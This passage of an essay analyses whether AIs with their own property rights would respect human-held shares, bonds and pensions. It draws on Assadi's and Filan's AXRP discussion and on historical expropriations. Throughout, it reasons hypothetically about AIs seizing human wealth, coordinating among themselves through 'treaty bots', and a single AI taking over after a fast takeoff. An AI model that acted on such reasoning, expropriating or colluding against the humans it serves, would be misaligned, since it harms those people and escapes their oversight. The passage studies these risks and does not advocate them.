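Sandleris thinks Brazil kept paying its foreign debt after its 2002 election partly to reassure entrepreneurs and investors in general, not just its creditors. As Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva headed for the presidency that year, investors worried about his party's attitude to property rights, and the stock market lost a third of its value between January and the October election. Once in office, Lula made painful budget adjustments so that Brazil could keep paying.

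He adds that a government's wish to prove itself by repaying supports less debt when it has other costly ways to do so. AIs might have several, such as letting one another inspect their code, training data and records of past decisions. An AI that could show its partners directly how it would treat them would have less need to prove itself by paying pensioners.

The historical evidence for a single, general reputation is mixed. If investors treated every broken promise alike, a government that had defaulted would have no reputation left to protect and might as well seize foreign-owned firms at the same time. Tomz and Wright found that defaults and expropriations came in alternating waves, which seems to contradict this. But nearly 70 percent of the countries in their data either did both at some point between 1929 and 2004 or did neither, far more than chance would explain, so some governments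 do seem less reliable in general. The waves may also partly reflect what there was to take, because expropriations peaked when direct investment made up more of what developing countries owed foreigners, and the defaults of the 1980s followed a surge in lending.

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, model someone who bargains with several parties at once and has a single reputation with all of them, and so cannot look tough to one while giving way to another. The paper suggests that small creditors who hold out against a state may get unusually good terms because the state has more at stake in its other negotiations. Human claimholders could benefit in the same way from being a minor party, but only if AIs saw the treatment of humans and of AIs as signs of the same character. Even then, a party that made a concession to humans would show other AIs that it gives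 way, which it might prefer to hide.

### Assadi's argument

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, thinks AIs would have a strong reason to care how other AIs treat human property. He proposes giving AIs the right to refuse work, earn wages, make contracts and own property such as shares, bonds or land. He would give these rights only to AIs whose goals persist from one situation to the next, which in his view excludes the models of early 2026. An AI with savings would lose something if the legal order broke down. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and buy paperclips, and it might prefer that to the risks of a revolt.

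He then argues that secure property is a convention, somewhat like driving on the right. Each owner respects other people's property because they respect his, and this can work even between strangers who don't like or trade with one another. The convention doesn't seem to depend on human instincts, since many hunter-gatherer groups forced good hunters to share their kills and punished or even killed those who refused. AIs could therefore adopt it without sharing human nature.

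If AIs took humans' property, each AI would have to wonder whether its own would be taken next. Even an AI that felt safe would have less to buy, because others would work and invest less if they might lose what they earned. Assadi concludes that AIs would leave human property alone even if humans produced nothing and lived on their investments. Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights, by contrast, depends on AIs wanting to buy human labor.

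To show how the convention works today, he asks why the other 49 states don't seize everything in Alaska, worth about $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win a war. He grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks they hold back mainly because nobody else's property would seem safe afterward. This is plausible because the seizure would yield about $3,000 for each American outside Alaska. The rest of the country owns well over $100 trillion in property, so a 1 percent fall in its value would wipe out the gain.

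But Alaska is an easier case than an AI-run economy. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, points out that Alaskans own guns and could make an invasion costly. Other Americans can also easily imagine themselves in an Alaskan's place, while an AI might find it much harder to see itself in a retired human who produces nothing. Assadi describes Alaska as a hypothetical, not as evidence.

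The argument is also stronger for some of our retiree's claims than for others. AIs would own shares and bonds too, so they might see an attack on hers as a threat to theirs. They probably wouldn't draw state pensions, so a cut to hers would worry them less.

Someone would first have to build AIs that keep their wages, and a company that had paid to train them might see little reason to do so. Assadi told Filan that companies could train AIs to hand most of their wages back, or could keep a stake in each AI's earnings. Filan replied that companies able to do that could train AIs to do whatever people wanted, which would make property rights much less important. Assadi expects the first AIs to be easy to train this way, but he thinks the values of later generations will drift, and he wants property law to protect people by then. That would require the later AIs to have substantial savings,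 because an AI that had always handed over nearly all its wages would have little property to fear losing.

### How much fear would be enough

Suppose humans hold 5 of an economy's 100 units of wealth, AIs hold the other 95, and investors require a return of 10 percent. The AIs' holdings then pay 9.5 a year. If AIs took the humans' 5 and became nervous enough to require 11 percent forever, that income would be worth only 9.5 / 0.11 = 86.4, so they would lose about 8.6 to gain 5. If the required return rose only to 10.5 percent, they would lose about 4.5 and come out slightly ahead.

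AIs would break even at a permanent rise of 0.56 percentage points. That is roughly what an investor would demand for bearing a 1-in-200 chance each year of losing everything. The break-even point depends heavily on how much humans own. If humans hold H percent of all wealth, it is 10 × H / (100 − 2H) percentage points:

| Human share of wealth | Rise in the required return at which AIs break even |
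|---|---|
| 20 percent | 3.3 points |
| 5 percent | 0.56 points |
| 1 percent | 0.10 points |

So the precedent effect could protect human holders better as their share of the economy shrank, because AIs would gain less by taking human assets and would have more of their own to lose. This assumes that taking a small share would frighten AIs as much as taking a large one, and it might not.

A permanent rise is also a strong assumption, because investors seem to forgive states quickly. Sandleris reports that in one sample of 31 emerging markets, governments paid about 4 percentage points more to borrow in the year after a default and 2.5 points more in the next, and then the difference disappeared. If the return required on all AI holdings rose by the same amounts for two years, the holdings would lose about 5.2, barely more than the 5 gained. The second-year figure is statistically uncertain,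 and without it the loss would be 3.3. After defaults between 1880 and 1914, the rise was only about 0.9 points and faded rapidly. A one-year rise of that size would cost AIs 0.8.

Lower prices would also overstate the AIs' loss as a group, because much of what each AI feared losing would go to other AIs. The group would lose only what it spent on guards, what was destroyed in fights, and the gains from projects it decided not to build. If the required return rose from 10 to 11 percent, for example, nobody would build a power plant that costs 100 and earns 10.5 a year, though it would have been worth 105 at 10 percent. If the AIs lost only 2 in total, all from projects they gave up, taking the humans' 5 would still leave them 3 better off.

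The comparison changes again if one AI acts alone. Suppose it owns 10 of the AIs' 95 units and takes all 5 from the humans. If the required return rises to 11 percent, its holdings lose 0.9 and those of the other AIs lose 7.7. Because it loses much less than it takes, fear of weakening property in general would not be enough to stop it, and the other AIs would have to do so.

### Whether AIs would police one another

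Filan worried that once one AI had taken some human property, the others would have less reason to hold back. He imagined that each AI had perhaps a 0.5 percent chance of taking some. If the chances are independent, there is a 39 percent probability that at least one of 100 such AIs would do so, and a 99 percent probability that at least one of 1,000 would.

In the AXRP interview, Assadi called this somewhat concerning and replied that AIs might police one another, because an unpunished theft would undermine the whole system. In the example above, they would have reason to, since they would collectively lose up to 7.7 if they did nothing. But each AI would prefer that another did the policing, and the thief could offer the strongest of them a share of the 5. If the thief were itself the strongest, the others might not be able to stop it.

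AIs would also have to feel threatened. People call the police about a burglary next door because the burglar might come to their house. AIs would have less reason to act if they thought the burglar would only target humans.

### Taking from those who produce nothing

AIs might reassure one another with a simple rule that protects property only for those who do useful work. Filan thought this would be reasonable from the AIs' point of view. Property rights encourage people to work and invest, and AIs would lose none of that benefit by taking from humans who did neither.

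Assadi argues that the AIs would expect to become useless too. He imagines three kinds of AI, the weak A, the more capable B and the very capable C, all of which work at first. Newer models eventually leave the A's with nothing to do, but the A's still own their savings. If the A's had earlier agreed that the useless could lose their property, they would now be in the same position as the humans. Assadi also suggests that AIs might want to retire, though he doesn't rely on this. Filan doubts that anyone would build a working AI that wanted to.

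If he is right, faster progress in AI could make human property safer. An AI that discounts the future at 10 percent a year and expects to be obsolete in two years values a dollar of its retirement savings at 83 cents today. If it expects to be useful for another thirty years, it values that dollar at 6 cents and has much less reason to protect the property of those who are no longer useful.

But an AI might not need retirement savings. It could spend everything before it became obsolete, or give it to a newer AI that shared its goals. An AI that wants paperclips has no obvious reason to care whether it or its successor buys them. Assadi's argument is strongest if AIs want to keep control of their own wealth or do not trust the next generation to want the same things.

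A known end to progress would also be a problem, because the last generation of AIs would never become obsolete and could take from the useless without fear. The generation before it would foresee this and expect to lose its savings however it treated humans, so it would have no reason to hold back either. The same reasoning would apply to every earlier generation. Filan raised the possibility that AIs might eventually reach the limits of what matter can do. Assadi replied that changes in society, or even in fashion, could still make old AIs obsolete, since the AIs that were best at making one popular toy might not be the best at making the next. Even if progress did end, the argument from a last generation would fail if no generation knew that it was the last.

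Filan's hardest example is how people treat animals. People may soon be surpassed by something more capable, and by Assadi's reasoning they should spare pigs so that AIs will learn to spare people. Most people eat pigs anyway. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about how future AIs might judge them, while AIs will know from the start that better AIs are coming. He also said that pigs cannot bargain and do not respect anyone else's rights. These differences are real, but Filan's impression is that most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarian, even though they have thought about humanity's successors more than almost anyone.

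### AIs that never become obsolete

Some AIs might avoid obsolescence by upgrading themselves. Assadi asks why people could not do the same. Filan thinks it would be much easier for AIs, since engineers can look up how they trained an AI, examine its artificial neurons and design it to accept improvements, while nobody designed the human brain for that. Assadi suggests that a digital copy of a human mind could have many of the same advantages. That may be true, but it would help our retiree only if she were willing and able to become one.

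Even if the best AIs were safe from obsolescence, they might depend on weaker AIs that were not. In Filan's example, top AIs make up 60 percent of the workforce, weaker AIs 40 percent, and humans none. If the top AIs took the humans' property, the weaker ones might fear for their own savings and stop working, or demand higher wages to make up for the risk. Assadi thinks this could make the seizure too expensive.

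Suppose output is 100 a year, of which 5 goes to humans who hold financial claims and 40 to the weaker AIs as wages. The top AIs would save 5 a year by refusing to pay humans, so they would lose money overall only if the weaker AIs responded by raising their wages more than 12.5 percent. A rise that large might be hard to sustain if the top AIs could replace the weaker ones. Filan suggested that the top AIs could seize the weaker AIs' computers and run more copies of themselves.

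Assadi replied that an AI facing seizure could destroy the computers it runs on, leaving nothing to take. He also expects that small, cheap AIs will always be the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs, so anyone who wiped them out would have to build more. Filan thought that owners would protect valuable computers better, and both agreed that this was an open question. The replacements are a bigger problem for Assadi's case, because new small AIs would have no savings and their makers could train them not to want any. They might therefore not care what had happened to anyone else's savings.

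### Other rules that AIs could adopt

Assadi acknowledges that AIs will keep today's convention only while they would lose more than they gained by switching to another. He considers three alternatives, under which property belongs to a single AI, to the AIs that are best at coordinating, or to all AIs and no humans.

A single AI could take everything if it became far more capable than everyone else before anyone could respond, and it would have no fellow owners to alarm. Assadi judges how likely this is using a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which r is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research effort doubles. Because better software also speeds up research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. For example, if r is 2, doubling research effort makes the software four times as efficient, and the next doubling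 of effort comes sooner. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises by only 41 percent, and the next doubling of effort takes longer.

From past data, Assadi thought r for AI was about as likely to be above 1 as below. But researchers made their past progress while their supplies of chips and data were growing, and a very fast takeoff would leave no time to add much more of either. Around the turn of 2026, he therefore put the chance of such a takeoff at 5 to 10 percent. He expects AIs to remain better than people at some tasks and worse at others for a long time, so that they work alongside people and build up property under human law.

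He told Filan that the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement would be around 5 to 10 percent even if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. Much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that one AI, or a tightly coordinated society of AIs, quickly outgrows the rest of the economy. He thinks one slow-growing AI without rivals, or twenty fast-growing ones, would be less dangerous than a single fast-growing one but more dangerous than many AIs that develop slowly.

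If many AIs could make perfectly binding agreements, they could agree to take humans' property but never one another's. Assadi doubts that they could make such agreements. Even fully rational parties fail to reach deals when they hide information from each other or cannot commit to keeping a promise later. AIs might share their internal code as proof of good faith, but neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the networks themselves. They might instead jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI whose only job is to enforce an agreement, but one party could hide a back door in it, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to check for one.

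These are good reasons to expect AI treaties to fail sometimes, but in the earlier example, AIs would still come out ahead as long as the agreement kept the yearly risk of losing everything below about 1 in 200. If a treaty bot held the rise in the required return to 0.1 points, AIs would lose 0.9 and gain 5. Better coordination might help humans only if they were parties to the agreement, and AIs would have no need to include them once AIs could protect themselves without human participation.

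Assadi thinks that large differences in sophistication are compatible with shared rights. A man selling ice cream on the beach may not understand Amazon's contracts or software, but Amazon still doesn't take his cart. In the AXRP interview, Filan wondered whether AIs might have ways of coordinating that people could not learn, as people have language and ants do not. AIs might, for example, run detailed simulations of a business partner before making a deal. Assadi replied that people would still keep the kinds of property they could understand, if they and the AIs had started out under the same law. But Amazon also leaves the cart alone because the police would stop it from taking it, so the example is little evidence of what Amazon would do if it ran the police.

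Property rights for AIs alone would be the simplest alternative to explain, because every AI would know it was protected. Assadi sees no strong reason for AIs to divide themselves from humans in this way, since the world has many obvious divisions and most of them don't lead to war. AIs with different goals and owners might form alliances that included humans, or fight among themselves. He thinks the division would become dangerous mainly if people denied all AIs legal rights, which would give them a shared grievance, or if a powerful and separate society of AIs suddenly confronted humanity.

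Shared rights might remove the grievance, but AIs could still find it useful to distinguish between humans and AIs. An AI that expects to become obsolete has reason to fear a rule against anyone who is no longer useful, because the rule could later apply to it. It could support a rule against humans with much less fear of being next, since it will never become human.

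## Can one group be expropriated while everyone else stays secure?

AIs could take human property without fearing for their own only if they expected the taking to stop at humans. Governments have often practiced selective expropriation, taking the property of one identifiable group while still protecting everyone else's. The reactions of other owners in those cases are probably the best evidence on whether AIs would fear for their own property.

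The economic damage that follows a seizure is hard to interpret because it can have two causes. Other owners may stop investing for fear of being next, and the new owners may not know how to run what they have taken. Only the first would discourage seizing assets from people who no longer do any of the work.

### War Communism

Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalized Russian industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and suppressed private trade. Guive Assadi uses these policies, known as War Communism, as his main example of what happens when nobody's property is safe. In the AXRP interview he said that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people.

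Historians also find that Russia's economy collapsed. *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011) reconstructs the country's national income year by year from production records. Income was nearly a fifth below its 1913 level in 1917 and more than three fifths below it by 1921, so it roughly halved in the four years after the revolution. In spring 1919, the average worker in Petrograd was eating fewer than 1,600 calories a day.

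It is unclear how much of this the attack on property caused, because a civil war was destroying the country at the same time. Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*, find that until 1917 Russia had coped with the First World War no worse than the other continental powers. Much greater destruction came afterward, when the fighting, the breakdown of the state and the seizures all happened together. The cause of the recovery is also unclear. Lenin allowed some private property again, and by 1928 national income was almost 10 percent above its 1913 level, but by then the country was also at peace.

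Even if the seizures caused most of the damage, they were not selective. The Bolsheviks took from factory owners, traders and peasants, and in 1918 they also repudiated the state's foreign debts, including some $4.5 billion borrowed during the war. A peasant who grew more than his family needed could expect to lose the rest. This history would give AIs a good reason not to abolish property among themselves, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if they took only from humans.

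### The English monasteries

Henry VIII's government closed England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540 and took their land. The victims were easy to identify because the land belonged to communities of monks and nuns rather than families. The Crown sold much of the land to lay buyers and paid pensions to many of the former monks.

*The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2021) compares parishes affected by the closures with unaffected ones. The monasteries had not been free to sell their land, but it carried fewer of the feudal tenancies that made other land hard to trade and improve. Once the Crown had sold it, the new owners could use it commercially, while the old tenancies survived elsewhere, in some cases until the twentieth century. The affected parishes later had more gentry, more innovation in farming and higher yields.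 More of their people worked outside agriculture, and they eventually had more industry.

So the seizure did not ruin the places where it happened and probably helped them. But a comparison between parishes cannot show whether the seizure frightened landowners across the country. Suppose fear had cut investment by 5 percent in every parish, and the new land market had raised it by 15 percent in the formerly monastic ones. The comparison would show the 15 percent gain but miss the 5 percent loss, because every parish had the same loss.

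The politics of the time suggest that lay owners felt fairly safe. Everyone who had bought monastic land had a reason to defend the new titles, and when Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, she left the buyers in possession. In 1547 the Crown had extended its seizures to the chantries, endowments that paid priests to say masses for the dead, but these were also church property.

This precedent is unwelcome for human holders because output probably rose when the land changed hands. AIs might expect a similar gain from taking over land that people use for houses and gardens. They would expect less such gain from taking our retiree's index fund, since AIs would already be deciding how the firms in it used their capital.

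### Uganda's Asians

In August 1972 Idi Amin, who had seized power the year before, gave Uganda's Asians 90 days to leave. Many came from families that had arrived under British rule, and they controlled much of the country's trade and industry. Amin aimed the announcement at non-citizens and blamed British passport holders in particular, according to Carleton University's *The Expulsion of the South Asian Community in Uganda*. In practice, ancestry mattered more than citizenship. The Economist's *From Kampala to the Cabinet Room* puts the number of people of Asian descent at about 76,000, and Good Authority reports that only 1,500 were left at the deadline. Those who left had vacated 5,655 farms, ranches and estates, which went to a new government board.

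The expulsion was very popular, so most other Ugandans evidently did not think they would be next, but many of them were wrong. The Independent (Uganda) describes how Amin's campaign, which he called the Economic War, turned a great many non-Asian Ugandans into enemies of the state. According to a United Nations University study, business owners avoided investing because they feared expropriation. Investment fell from about 14 percent of GDP to half that in 1975, stayed even lower for the next six years, and had recovered only to about 12 percent by 1987.

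The rest of the economy suffered too. Fourie, in *Who was the Last King of Scotland?*, reports that it had grown by 4.8 percent a year between 1965 and 1970, and that government revenue fell by 40 percent within a year of the expulsion. Aliran's *Idi Amin's expulsion of Asians in 1972 devastated Uganda's economy* puts the fall in GDP at 5 percent between 1972 and 1975, and its figures for manufacturing imply a drop of about two-thirds by 1979. (The Economist's claim that Asians had accounted for about 90 percent of tax revenue is hard to square with a 40 percent fall, unless other people quickly took over much of their business and paid tax on it.)

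Kalyegira (2022), in *Asian expulsion plunges economy into a tailspin*, warns against blaming Uganda's economic decline entirely on the expulsion. Western countries boycotted Uganda, and armed groups sabotaged its coffee exports. The East African Community, whose railways carried the coffee to port, collapsed in 1977, and a war with Tanzania followed. Most of the new owners had also never run a business, and Amin put army officers in charge of the beer and soda companies.

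Investment had already halved by 1975, before the East African Community collapsed and the war began, which suggests that the seizures contributed. But part of the fall occurred because Asians stopped maintaining property they expected to lose, and more than 24,000 had left between 1969 and 1971 because of the previous government's measures. Uganda is therefore the best of these cases for the precedent effect, but it probably exaggerates the harm AIs would suffer from expropriating humans, because human shareholders would take no business skills with them. Asians have since returned to Uganda, and Kalyegira credits their businesses with 69 percent of the country's revenue, but AIs would have no similar reason to want human owners back.

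### Land taken from outsiders

Assadi's American example starts with Thomas Jefferson, who wanted the Cherokee and other tribes to switch from hunting to modern farming. They would then need perhaps a tenth of their land, and the United States could get the rest in exchange for plows and training. Assadi calls this a semi-coerced sale. The Cherokee adopted modern farming and a government much like the American one. White settlers moved onto their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, broke the treaties and had the Cherokee removed to what is now Oklahoma.

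Assadi argues that the removal was irrational as well as unjust. Tribes farther west learned that the United States did not keep its promises, so they became harder to negotiate with, and the wars against them became more costly. He gives no figures, but these losses need not have been large for him to be right. If the Cherokee land was worth 100 and Jefferson's plan would have secured 90 of that peacefully, Jackson's policy gained only another 10. Any loss above 10 from the later distrust would have made the policy a mistake.

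The same arithmetic is bad for human holders, because even the policy Assadi considers economically rational took nine-tenths of the land. An equivalent deal would leave our retiree with $4,000 of her $40,000 a year. She might still live as well as before if AI had made everything she bought 90 percent cheaper. Jefferson expected better farming to do roughly the same for the Cherokee. In the AXRP interview, Assadi said that if people denied AIs all rights and a war followed, people might end up like the Cherokee, with less than they were owed but still something.

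The tribes that became distrustful had reason to think they were next. White landowners had no such reason, and they gained from the removal because Georgia gave Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery. If an AI took human property one country at a time, people in the remaining countries might learn to resist, as the western tribes did. If it took everything at once, nobody would be left to learn from it, except perhaps other AIs that saw themselves as similar to humans.

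Assadi thinks the colonization of Tasmania is the most plausible case of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many of its technologies, perhaps including the ability to make fire. British settlers arrived in the early nineteenth century, killed many of the Tasmanians in small clashes, and moved the survivors to a settlement on another island, where most of them died. Nothing in Assadi's account suggests that the settlers then feared losing their own farms.

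He gives two reasons why AIs and humans would be different. The gap in technology between the British and the Tasmanians was enormous from the start, and they had never shared a system of property. He also says the Tasmanians had no authorities for the British to negotiate with. That seems too strong, because in the early 1830s George Augustus Robinson, acting for the colonial government, persuaded many of the survivors to give themselves up. Talks were possible, but the British had no need to keep their promises.

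### Mexico's protected factories

Haber, Razo and Maurer (2003), in *The Politics of Property Rights*, studied Mexico from 1876 to 1929, a period that included the long rule of Porfirio Díaz, a revolution and years of revolts. Using data on individual firms and whole industries, they found that the turmoil had little effect on the size, ownership or productivity growth of manufacturing, except between 1914 and 1917. This suggests that property can be secure for some people and not others, since investment should otherwise have stopped when the state fell apart.

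Haber and colleagues argue that factory owners relied on selective rather than general protection. The government gave selected owners favors, such as tariffs on competing imports, and the owners shared the extra profits with people the government could not risk angering. Those people would lose money if the government turned against the owners, so they had their own reason to stop it. Haber and colleagues call this arrangement vertical political integration. Politically powerful individuals enforced it under Díaz, and the labor movement did so after 1918, when it had become part of how Mexico was governed.

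Suppose a factory is worth 150 to its owners but only 100 to a government that seizes it, because the government would run it badly. The government could offer a general up to 100 not to intervene. The owners could promise him payments worth 110 for as long as they kept the factory, and still have 40 left. He would do better to protect them, even if the same government was seizing other people's property.

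Manufacturers may have been unusually lucky. In 1916 the revolutionary government took over the banks that issued Mexico's paper money and used their reserves of gold and silver. In 1938, nine years after the period that Haber and colleagues studied, Mexico seized the foreign-owned oil companies. Haber and colleagues also show only that well-connected manufacturers kept investing. Disorder may still have harmed the economy, since people without such protection may have started fewer businesses.

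Still, this is the strongest historical challenge to Assadi's view. If each AI had its own powerful protector, it could see humans lose everything and keep building factories without believing that property in general was safe.

### What kept the line in place

In four of these five cases of selective expropriation, owners outside the targeted group mostly stayed secure. Uganda is the exception. This is weak evidence, because if other owners stayed secure only half the time, we would still see at least four successes in five randomly chosen cases about 19 percent of the time. The sample also isn't random. Historians write much less about seizures that a government considered but dropped for fear of scaring investors, and those would be the cases where the precedent effect worked best. In every case, too, the people taking property still needed other people's work. We can't use these cases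 to estimate how likely AIs would be to take human property, but they do suggest what would make it easier.

Expropriating one group without alarming everyone else is easier when a clear marker sets the group apart, because others can see that they are safe. Monks, for example, had taken vows, and the Cherokee belonged to a known tribe. The marker is less reliable when the people taking the property can change who counts as a member of the group. Assadi gives the example of Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who wrote the poem that begins "First they came". Niemöller supported Hitler at first and did not object to discrimination against the people he considered Jews. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians with recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

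The line between humans and AIs would be about as clear as any in history, as long as it depended on who someone was. It would be less clear for firms and funds that humans and AIs owned together, or for digital copies of human minds, if any existed.

How much the takers lost depended more on the victims' role in production and credit. Uganda struggled to run its shops and factories without their owners, while England could still farm without monks. Conquerors have often spared people they needed. Assadi points out that the Spanish gave the Aztec royal family noble status because this made Mexico easier to govern. That complicates Lermen's use of the Aztecs as a warning. Assadi also recounts how the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their land into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them that they would do better to tax it.

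During the transition, human owners might be much like Uganda's Asians, because AI-run firms would still depend on human-run businesses and human lenders. Later, the owners would be more like the monks, because production would continue without them and AIs could lend to one another.

Assadi argues that it matters a lot whether the two sides start out under the same law. It did in Tasmania, where the British recognized no Tasmanian title to the land. But a shared legal system did not prevent the other seizures. The monks held their land under the same law as their neighbors, and Parliament changed that law. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia ignored the ruling. Uganda seized businesses that Asians owned under Ugandan law.

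Expropriation may have alarmed others more when the victims shared the takers' legal system. After Parliament abolished one kind of church property, it soon abolished another, and Amin's government went on to target other people who had lived under the same laws as the Asians. When the victims were outside the takers' legal system, or only partly inside it, those who became afraid were mostly other outsiders. People would therefore have some reason to insist that their shares and bonds follow exactly the same rules as those of AIs. A separate register or tax for human-owned claims would make it easier to take them without worrying anyone else.

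Finally, it mattered whether people outside the targeted group had guarantees of their own. The English landowners who bought monastic land sat in the Parliament that would have had to approve another seizure. White Georgians could vote, and Mexican manufacturers had the backing of generals and later unions. Ugandan business owners had no ally who could stop Amin. AIs might also have guarantees, such as treaty bots or stakes in each other's firms, and would then have less to fear from taking human property.

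People could try to buy the same kind of protection by offering powerful AIs a share of their income, but they would lack the Mexican owners' advantage. Those owners could outbid the government because their factory was worth more in their hands, whereas a share in an AI-run firm pays the same dividend whoever owns it. If our retiree offered an AI $10,000 of her $40,000 a year to protect her, the deciding party could offer the AI $11,000 of that income to stand aside and keep the remaining $29,000 for itself. She could raise her offer, but the deciding party could outbid her each time until she had almost nothing left. She could win only if refusing to pay her would harm the deciding party in other ways, or if the AI did not trust that party to keep paying.

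## How shares, bonds and pensions could lose value without a default

Whoever decides what human holders receive could give them less without refusing any payment. Our retiree could keep receiving every payment she was owed while the money bought less, or while everyone else's wealth grew so fast that hers became negligible by comparison. Most of the defenses discussed so far, from lawsuits to the fear among AIs that they may be next, start when somebody notices a broken promise.

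### Why owners of old capital fall behind

In 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that people could own all the capital when AI takes off, keep every legal right to it, and still end up with a small part of the economy. He compares them to the landed aristocracies of the Industrial Revolution. Before then, most capital was farmland, so these families owned most of it, and they also ran the governments. Industry needed enormous investment in canals, railways and factories, and nobody was better placed to supply it. Yet within one or two centuries the aristocrats had become minor players at best, and in many countries this happened without violence.

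Part of the reason is that industry changed what counted as capital. A farm's yield was fairly predictable, so a landlord could take almost everything a tenant produced beyond his keep. He could not do that to a factory owner. Suppose a field rents for 10 a year as farmland, and a factory on it would earn 200 before rent. A landlord who knew this and had no competitors could ask for nearly 200. But he sees only what the neighboring fields rent for, and their owners want the factory too, so he might get 15. The other 185 a year starts a new fortune. Millidge expects AIs to build up wealth in the same way, out of gains that human investors don't understand well enough to claim. (An AI would need the right to own property for this, or at least control of a company.)

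Investors can try to protect themselves with index funds, which hold a little of everything, but Millidge doubts that any index covers enough. In an economic revolution, most of the growth happens in a few new sectors and often in new firms, which a fund that holds only listed shares cannot buy. Some of those firms start small and grow so profitably that they never need much outside money.

Even if newcomers get only a small part of new wealth, the original owners' share of the economy can shrink substantially over time, because newcomers become owners who share in later growth. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, newcomers get 10 percent of the new wealth and existing owners split the rest in proportion to their holdings. After ten doublings, the economy is about 1,000 times as large and the original owners have 60 percent of it. If newcomers get half of the new wealth each time,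 the original owners end up with less than 6 percent. Ten doublings take more than 230 years at 3 percent annual growth, but only 26 years at 30 percent, so the retiree might live to see them. Millidge guesses that even today existing owners get less than half of new value.

The comparison with aristocrats is probably too gloomy in one respect. AI companies need far more outside money than most early factories did, and investors who provide it can bargain for a good part of the gains. Anthropic, which makes the AI Claude, had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). But anyone who bought its shares only after the listing, including any index fund limited to listed firms, missed its growth before then.

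### A smaller share of a much larger economy

Human owners can also fall behind by spending more of their income than AIs do. Suppose humans own 90 percent of all wealth and AIs own 10 percent. All capital returns 30 percent a year, AIs save everything, and humans spend a third of their return. Human wealth then grows by 20 percent a year and AI wealth by 30 percent.

| Year | Human wealth, as a multiple of the start | Human share of all wealth |
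|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90 percent |
| 20 | 38 | 64 percent |
| 30 | 237 | 45 percent |
| 50 | 9,100 | 14 percent |

After 20 years, human wealth and yearly consumption have both grown about 38-fold, but the human share of wealth has fallen from 90 percent to about 64 percent. This fall comes from dilution alone, since human investors earn as much on each dollar as AIs do.

Millidge expects most people to live much better than they do now, just as many descendants of aristocrats have comforts that their ancestors lacked. Whether their smaller share of total wealth matters depends on what they want to buy. Factories could make 38 times as many chairs and medicines, but the amount of land would barely change. If land prices rose in step with total wealth, human wealth in the example would buy 28 percent less land after 20 years and 84 percent less after 50. Political influence may be like land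 in this respect, since a lobbyist's budget counts for little if opponents' budgets have grown faster.

The result also depends heavily on how much people save. If they spent their whole return, their wealth would stop growing, and their share would drop below 5 percent within 20 years. Our retiree spends everything her fund pays out. With labor's share of income close to zero, she has no wages to save, so her holding can grow only if the firms in the fund reinvest part of what they earn.

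### Shares without votes

Finally, Millidge argues that shareholders have very little control over what they own. Managers know the business better, and an investor with a small stake in hundreds of firms has little reason to watch any one of them. AI managers would be faster and better informed, which would increase managers' advantage over shareholders. If they awarded themselves new shares each year equal to 3 percent of the existing ones, the fraction of the firm held by an investor who never sold would shrink by about 45 percent in 20 years. Shareholders who objected could vote out the board only if they had enough votes.

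Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41 percent had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders of these companies usually keep most of the votes, so buyers of the newly listed shares can't outvote them.

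Anthropic's structure gives public shareholders almost no control. A company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders holds a single special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide but no right to profit. Issuing more stock cannot dilute that vote. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the special share. A separate trust elects a majority of the board. Anthropic warns buyers of the public shares in its prospectus that they generally won't be able to affect any vote.

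The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, which gives them a reason to care about the shares' value. But each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven founders together would then own roughly 2 percent of the company, so a dollar diverted from shareholders would cost them about 2 cents. Anthropic defends the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and some investors may be glad to put that mission first. Someone who lived on the shares would depend on the judgment of a few people they could not replace.

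So far, investors do not seem to have lost out by giving up their votes. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because the founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control. Those founders also had to hire people and answer to courts, and an AI-run firm might not have to do either.

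A firm can also delay paying its shareholders. Mowshowitz heads his notes on Anthropic's payouts "There Will Be No Dividends". Paying none is normal for a fast-growing company that has better uses for the money. If the firms in our retiree's fund cut their payouts from half of earnings to a quarter, her $12,000 would fall to $6,000. She could make up the difference by selling shares, but buyers pay for shares because they expect somebody to receive distributions eventually. Managers who always found something else to build could postpone those distributions forever without refusing anyone a payment.

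### Inflation with a cap on interest

A government can pay a bond in full and on time with money that has lost much of its value. If a bond pays interest at rate i and prices rise at rate π, the holder's real return is

(1 + i) / (1 + π) − 1.

A retiree holds a $100,000 bond that pays 4 percent interest, or $4,000 a year. If inflation is 7 percent, her real return is −2.8 percent a year. After ten years, the $4,000 buys about what $2,000 buys now, and the principal has also lost about half its purchasing power.

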